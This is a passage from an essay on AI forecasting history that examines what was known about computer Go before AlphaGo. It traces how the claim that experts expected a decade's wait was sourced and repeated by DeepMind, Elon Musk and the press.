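Anyone following the field could have known about the policy network. Silver and Hassabis reported that it predicted 57 percent of expert moves, up from a previous record of 44 percent. The advance was more gradual than those figures suggest, because Silver had helped write the 2014 paper that reported 55 percent. DeepMind then improved its networks by having them play thousands of games against each other.

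The value network was harder to foresee. Forecasters could have known of the idea, but they had no public evidence that it would work on the full board. On 8 January 2015, Jonas Kahn asked in Huang's email thread whether anyone had trained a network to evaluate positions. He suggested using each game's result, one or zero, as the target, so that the network would estimate the probability of winning. Darren Cook, who had lost the bet with John Tromp, wondered whether networks were better suited to suggesting moves and Monte Carlo search to scoring. Another subscriber, Stefan Kaitschick, thought the core lesson of Monte Carlo tree search was to "take your hands off that evaluation button". Tian and Zhu later proposed training a similar network, which they called a critic.

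Outsiders could tell that DeepMind was working on Go and keeping some of the work private, but they could only partly see how large the effort was. Maddison and colleagues had stated that their main goal was a strong Go program, and Silver told the email list that they had permission to release only what was in the paper. The 2014 paper had four authors, all of whom were among the twenty authors of the 2016 paper. Facebook had one researcher on the problem, according to Popular Science's *An Ancient Board Game Sparks New Rivalry Between Google and Facebook*.

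Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaGo's distributed version used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips. Facebook's tournament version had used 64 graphics chips. Nobody outside DeepMind could have known the exact figures, but people knew Google could supply such hardware. Hugh Perkins, a subscriber to the email list, had estimated in December 2014 that renting enough computing power to train Maddison and colleagues' network would cost about $2,000. He found this a bit high for a weekend's fun but "not outrageous at all" for an organisation.

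More hardware explains only part of AlphaGo's strength. In *Computers reach 6d on KGS*, Novack guessed that ten times as much computing power might be worth a stone or two, which agrees with Bob Hearn's conversion. Yet AlphaGo was more than four stones stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, since it gave each a four-stone handicap and still won 77 percent of its games against Crazy Stone and 86 percent against Zen.

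### Zen's seventh dan and Schaeffer's new estimate

On 28 January 2016, the day after DeepMind's announcement, a new version of Zen reached 7 dan on KGS. Brundage attributed the gain to neural networks, which Zen's programmers had reportedly added. A British 4 dan in the same forum thread was doubtful at first, because Zen had mostly given handicaps to weaker players and had played only one even game against a 7 dan.

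Three days later he found the rank more believable. Zen had beaten two 6 dans, two 7 dans and two 8 dans, one of them the European professional Pavol Lisý. Another poster pointed out that Lisý had received no komi for playing White, which gave Zen a small advantage. Zen ran on one server with two 12-core processors, so its progress suggests that small teams' programs would have started improving again without AlphaGo. It is unclear how quickly they would have reached the level of the best players. In February Zen beat Ida Atsushi, an 8-dan professional, but still had a four-stone handicap.

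Jonathan Schaeffer had written in July 2014 that programs would "eventually" match the best humans. He now thought AlphaGo could do it "within a year or two" with more work and computing power, according to Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*. He based this on AlphaGo's results, which showed that the gap to the top players had shrunk enormously.

Even so, Schaeffer said he would bet on Lee Sedol in March. He compared AlphaGo to a child prodigy without much experience, and recalled that Deep Blue took eight years to go from regularly beating grandmasters to beating Kasparov. AlphaGo beat Lee within seven weeks of the announcement, and Ke Jie after sixteen months. Schaeffer was judging AlphaGo by games it played in October, and DeepMind had five months to improve it before the match with Lee.

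## The claim since 2016 that experts were a decade out

When DeepMind announced in January 2016 that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, it added that people had expected this to take at least another ten years. Elon Musk, journalists and DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, have since repeated the claim in various forms, usually without evidence. The only version with references for the ten-year figure relies on Rémi Coulom's "maybe ten years" from 2014. But several people in Go and AI also said in early 2016 that they had expected it to take about that long.

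### The announcement

Silver and colleagues wrote in Nature that people had thought a win over a professional, without a handicap and on the full board, was "at least a decade away". Two of the three references they gave are surveys of the field, by Jonathan Schaeffer from 2000 and by Martin Müller from 2002. Both surveys are older than Monte Carlo tree search, so they cannot show what anyone expected of the programs of 2015. A forecast of "at least a decade" made in 2000 would have been correct.

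The other reference is the 2014 Wired article that quoted Coulom. Silver and colleagues changed his "maybe" to "at least" and presented one programmer's guess as a general opinion. They also ignored the time that had passed since he gave his estimate in March 2014. Ten years from then would have been early 2024, about eight and a half years after the match with Fan.

"Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search" could have cited the 2011 thesis of Aja Huang, one of its two lead authors, as evidence that others shared this opinion. Huang wrote that people were beginning to expect a program to beat the top players in ten or twenty years.

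In the blog post that accompanied the paper, Silver and Hassabis attributed the forecast to "experts" but named none. The target was now "one of the world's elite group of Go professionals". They counted Fan as elite, but Marie-Liesse Cauwet and Olivier Teytaud put him only among the top 600 to 700 players in the world in *Human vs Machine* (CNRS News, March 2016).

### Musk and the press

Business Insider's *A Google AI program just beat a human champion* first attributed the ten-year figure to the Nature paper, then stated as fact that "most experts in the field" had held this view. Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time* attributed it to "many" people and named no one who had made the forecast. The headline of MIT Technology Review's *Google's AI Masters the Game of Go a Decade Earlier Than Expected* did not match the article, which reported that a couple of years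 earlier most Go players and programmers had expected to wait several decades. The magazine gave no source for either figure.

On 9 March, after AlphaGo won its first game against Lee Sedol, Musk congratulated DeepMind on Twitter. He added that "many experts in the field" had thought AI was ten years away from achieving this, as Teslarati reported. The figure was still ten years, although Musk was now talking about a win over Lee, a much stronger player than Fan. Hoffman's *Elon Musk Says Google Deepmind's Go Victory Is a 10-Year Jump* applied the figure to AI as a whole, but a ten-year error about one game would not mean that the whole field had advanced by ten years. A year later, according to Computer Weekly's *AI*, Musk told an audience that people had expected a win at Go to take 20 years.

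The Christian Science Monitor's *In big win for AI, Google computer AlphaGo defeats legendary Go player* reported that many researchers had not expected AI to develop the necessary strategies until sometime in the 2020s, which fits Coulom's estimate. Engelking, in *Go, Go AlphaGo*, wrote that AI experts had considered even 2030 "a stretch". Neither article named an expert who had made the prediction it reported.

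### From one astrophysicist to "AI experts"

The longest predicted wait came from the astrophysicist Piet Hut, who told The New York Times in 1997 that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go. Smithsonian magazine's *Google's New AI Can Beat Human Champions at the Game of Go* quoted him in January 2016 and said the moment had arrived "a hundred years or so ahead of schedule". Hut's hundred years would have ended in 2097, so AlphaGo was about eighty years early.

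In March a user of Reddit's futurology forum posted the 1997 article. Tech Insider (2016) found it there and reported that AI experts in the 1990s had thought the task could take until 2100 or longer. The only person it quoted in support was Hut, whom it correctly described as an astrophysicist. The Go programmers in the 1997 article had given no date.

Tech Insider then cited the 2100 date alongside Musk's tweet to show how far AI had come since 1997, when many people thought the task was much more than "a mere decade" away. This compared a prediction by one astrophysicist, Hut, with one that Musk had attributed to unnamed experts. The reporter who interviewed Hut later recalled the hundred-year view as the prevailing wisdom, but in the summer of 1997 players of the Foresight Exchange put the chance of a computer champion before 2020 at about 60 percent.

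### The anniversary essay

Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, marked ten years since the match with Lee. He wrote that AlphaGo had become the first program to defeat a world champion "a decade before many experts thought possible". DeepMind's web page about AlphaGo has the same claim without the word "many".

"Thought possible" is a stronger claim than "expected". A person who expects something to take ten years may still think it could happen in five. Taken literally, Hassabis's sentence means that many experts had ruled out a win before about 2026, but he cited no one who had done so.

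| Date | Source | Who expected it | Expected wait or date | Evidence given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | Silver and colleagues | Not stated | At least a decade | Surveys from 2000 and 2002, Wired article quoting Coulom |
| January 2016 | Silver and Hassabis | Experts | At least 10 years | None |
| January 2016 | Business Insider | Most experts in the field | At least a decade | The Nature paper |
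| January 2016 | Scientific American | Many | At least 10 years | None |
| January 2016 | MIT Technology Review | Most players and programmers | Several decades | None |
| March 2016 | Musk, quoted by Teslarati | Many experts in the field | 10 years | None |
| March 2016 | The Christian Science Monitor | Many researchers | The 2020s | None |
| March 2016 | Tech Insider | AI experts in the 1990s | 2100 or later | Hut |
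| 2016 | Engelking | AI experts | 2030 or later | None |
| 2017 | Musk, quoted by Computer Weekly | People | 20 years | None |
| March 2026 | Hassabis | Many experts | A decade | None |

Of the eleven versions, only those in the Nature paper and Business Insider's article can be traced to Coulom. Most of the others probably come from DeepMind's announcement, but they cite no source for the figure.

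### What people remembered expecting

The claim has better support than these citations suggest. Jon Diamond, the president of the British Go Association, told Smithsonian magazine that he had not expected AlphaGo's success for "between five and ten years". Toby Manning, the association's treasurer, refereed the match with Fan and had expected Fan to win. He told Nature that Go players thought computers would reach professional level eventually, but that "the feeling was it was going to take another 10 years or so".

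Cauwet and Teytaud gave the same figure in CNRS News shortly before the match with Lee, writing that nobody in artificial intelligence had expected AlphaGo's progress for "another ten years or so". Teytaud's opinion deserves attention because he had helped write MoGo and had followed the field closely for years.

Conn (2016) reported similar remarks from AI researchers in *Are Humans Dethroned in Go*, an article for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology. Victoria Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, said that many experts had not expected AI to master Go in the next decade. Francesca Rossi of IBM said that researchers "did not expect this to happen so soon". Conn also quoted Stuart Russell and Bart Selman, who were both impressed but did not say when they had expected AI to master Go.

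Experienced Go programmers were surprised as well. David Fotland called the leap in performance "completely unexpected and unprecedented". Müller told Business Insider that if someone had asked him a week earlier whether this would happen, he would have said "no way".

These statements are good evidence that experts were surprised but weaker evidence that they had forecast a ten-year wait. Only Diamond gave a number of years for his own expectation, and his range started at five. Manning, Krakovna, Cauwet and Teytaud described what other people thought. Rossi, Fotland and Müller gave no date, and Müller's "no way" is consistent with an expected wait of either three years or fifteen.

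The statements may not be independent either. The Nature paper had already given the figure of a decade, and Cauwet and Teytaud cited it in their article. Diamond's range was different, which suggests it was his own. Journalists covering a surprising result also have a reason to quote people who were surprised. But people who know how something turned out often remember having thought it more likely than they really did. If anything, that would have made the waits they remembered expecting too short.

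### What people had said beforehand

A forecast written down before October 2015 carries more weight, because the result could not have influenced it. There are few of these from the last two years before the match:

| Forecaster | Made | Forecast | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coulom | March 2014 | A win without a handicap in "maybe ten years" | About 2024 |
| Nick Bostrom | 2014 | A win over the world champion in about a decade | About 2024 |
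| Hassabis | February 2015 | Go "solved", in the sense that Deep Blue solved chess | About 2016 |
| 21 players on Life in 19x19 | June 2015 | Computers at 9 dan | 2025 (median) |
| Simon Lucas | 2015 | A match win over top players in less than ten years | By 2025 |

Coulom's and Bostrom's forecasts support a figure of about ten years, although the dates they gave were only eight years after the match with Lee. Lucas set ten years as an upper limit, whereas DeepMind described it as a minimum. The forum poll fits DeepMind's wording best, since 18 of the 21 voters chose 2025 or later, but most of them were hobbyists. In January 2015, Michael Bowling forecast that it would take five years at most, but Miles Brundage did not publish this forecast until after AlphaGo had won.

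The most accurate forecast in the table came from Hassabis. Charles Matthews, a 3 dan amateur who had taught him Go at Cambridge, heard him speak there in February 2015. The next day, Matthews (2015) reported in *Go and AI*, a thread on Life in 19x19, that Hassabis had announced Go would be a solved problem for AI by about 2016. Matthews explained that the wording was his own and that he was sure Hassabis meant the level Deep Blue had reached in chess. Matthews also understood that DeepMind's program was already about as strong as Matthews himself.

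Most replies were sceptical. The poster palapiku, who in 2011 had guessed that better-than-human play was ten years away, offered to bet "a few grand" against the prediction. He thought DeepMind's neural network might be a significant breakthrough, but "probably not by 2016". Another poster, who did research on Go theory, would have been "more than surprised" to see a program stronger than the best human in 2016. A third, Codexus, had been hearing lately that computers would beat humans within a few years. He wasn't convinced, but his comment shows that short forecasts were already circulating among Go players.

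Hassabis's forecast shows that a date of about 2016 was public a year before the match with Lee, and that people who knew Go well found it hard to believe. The forecast is not evidence of what outside experts thought, because Hassabis knew how strong his program was and how many people were working on it.

Experts also made forecasts between the January announcement and the match in March. Fotland told Scientific American that he thought Lee Sedol would win but would be shocked by the program's strength, and Schaeffer also favoured Lee Sedol. Hajin Lee, the secretary general of the International Go Federation, gave each side a 50 percent chance. Selman told Conn that superhuman play now seemed "quite likely" to be within reach. Some specialists still underestimated AlphaGo after seeing its results, but these forecasts concerned a match a few weeks away and are not evidence that experts had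 expected to wait ten years.

### Brundage's objection

In his 2016 post, Brundage objected that he knew of no rigorous attempt to find out what experts expected of computer Go. He said the claim that a win was far off arguably rested on selected opinions and unscientific polls. He accepted that the result had surprised some AI experts and that Coulom knew the subject well. But he denied that experts had agreed on a long wait, and gave Bowling as a counterexample.

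He was right about the lack of a survey. Darren Cook had surveyed people in 1997, but that was too early to show what anyone expected in 2015. The show of hands at the Turing centenary in 2012 had no count and an ambiguous question, and the 2015 poll on Life in 19x19 was open to any forum member. Nobody can therefore say what the typical expert expected, or how many people "many experts" refers to.

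Brundage also argued that the few people who extrapolated from data had come close. That was true of Hiroshi Yamashita in 2011 but not of Bob Hearn, whose calculation pointed to 2040.

Brundage acknowledged that progress had slowed after 2011 and that Yamashita would probably have chosen a later date if he had repeated his calculation in early 2015, but he doubted that the date would have been ten or more years away. The result depends on which years the forecaster used, and Zen's pace after 2012 implied a wait of at least ten years. A careful forecaster could therefore have reached the ten-year figure from the programs' ranks alone, so Brundage's objection is weaker against that figure than against the claim that experts agreed.
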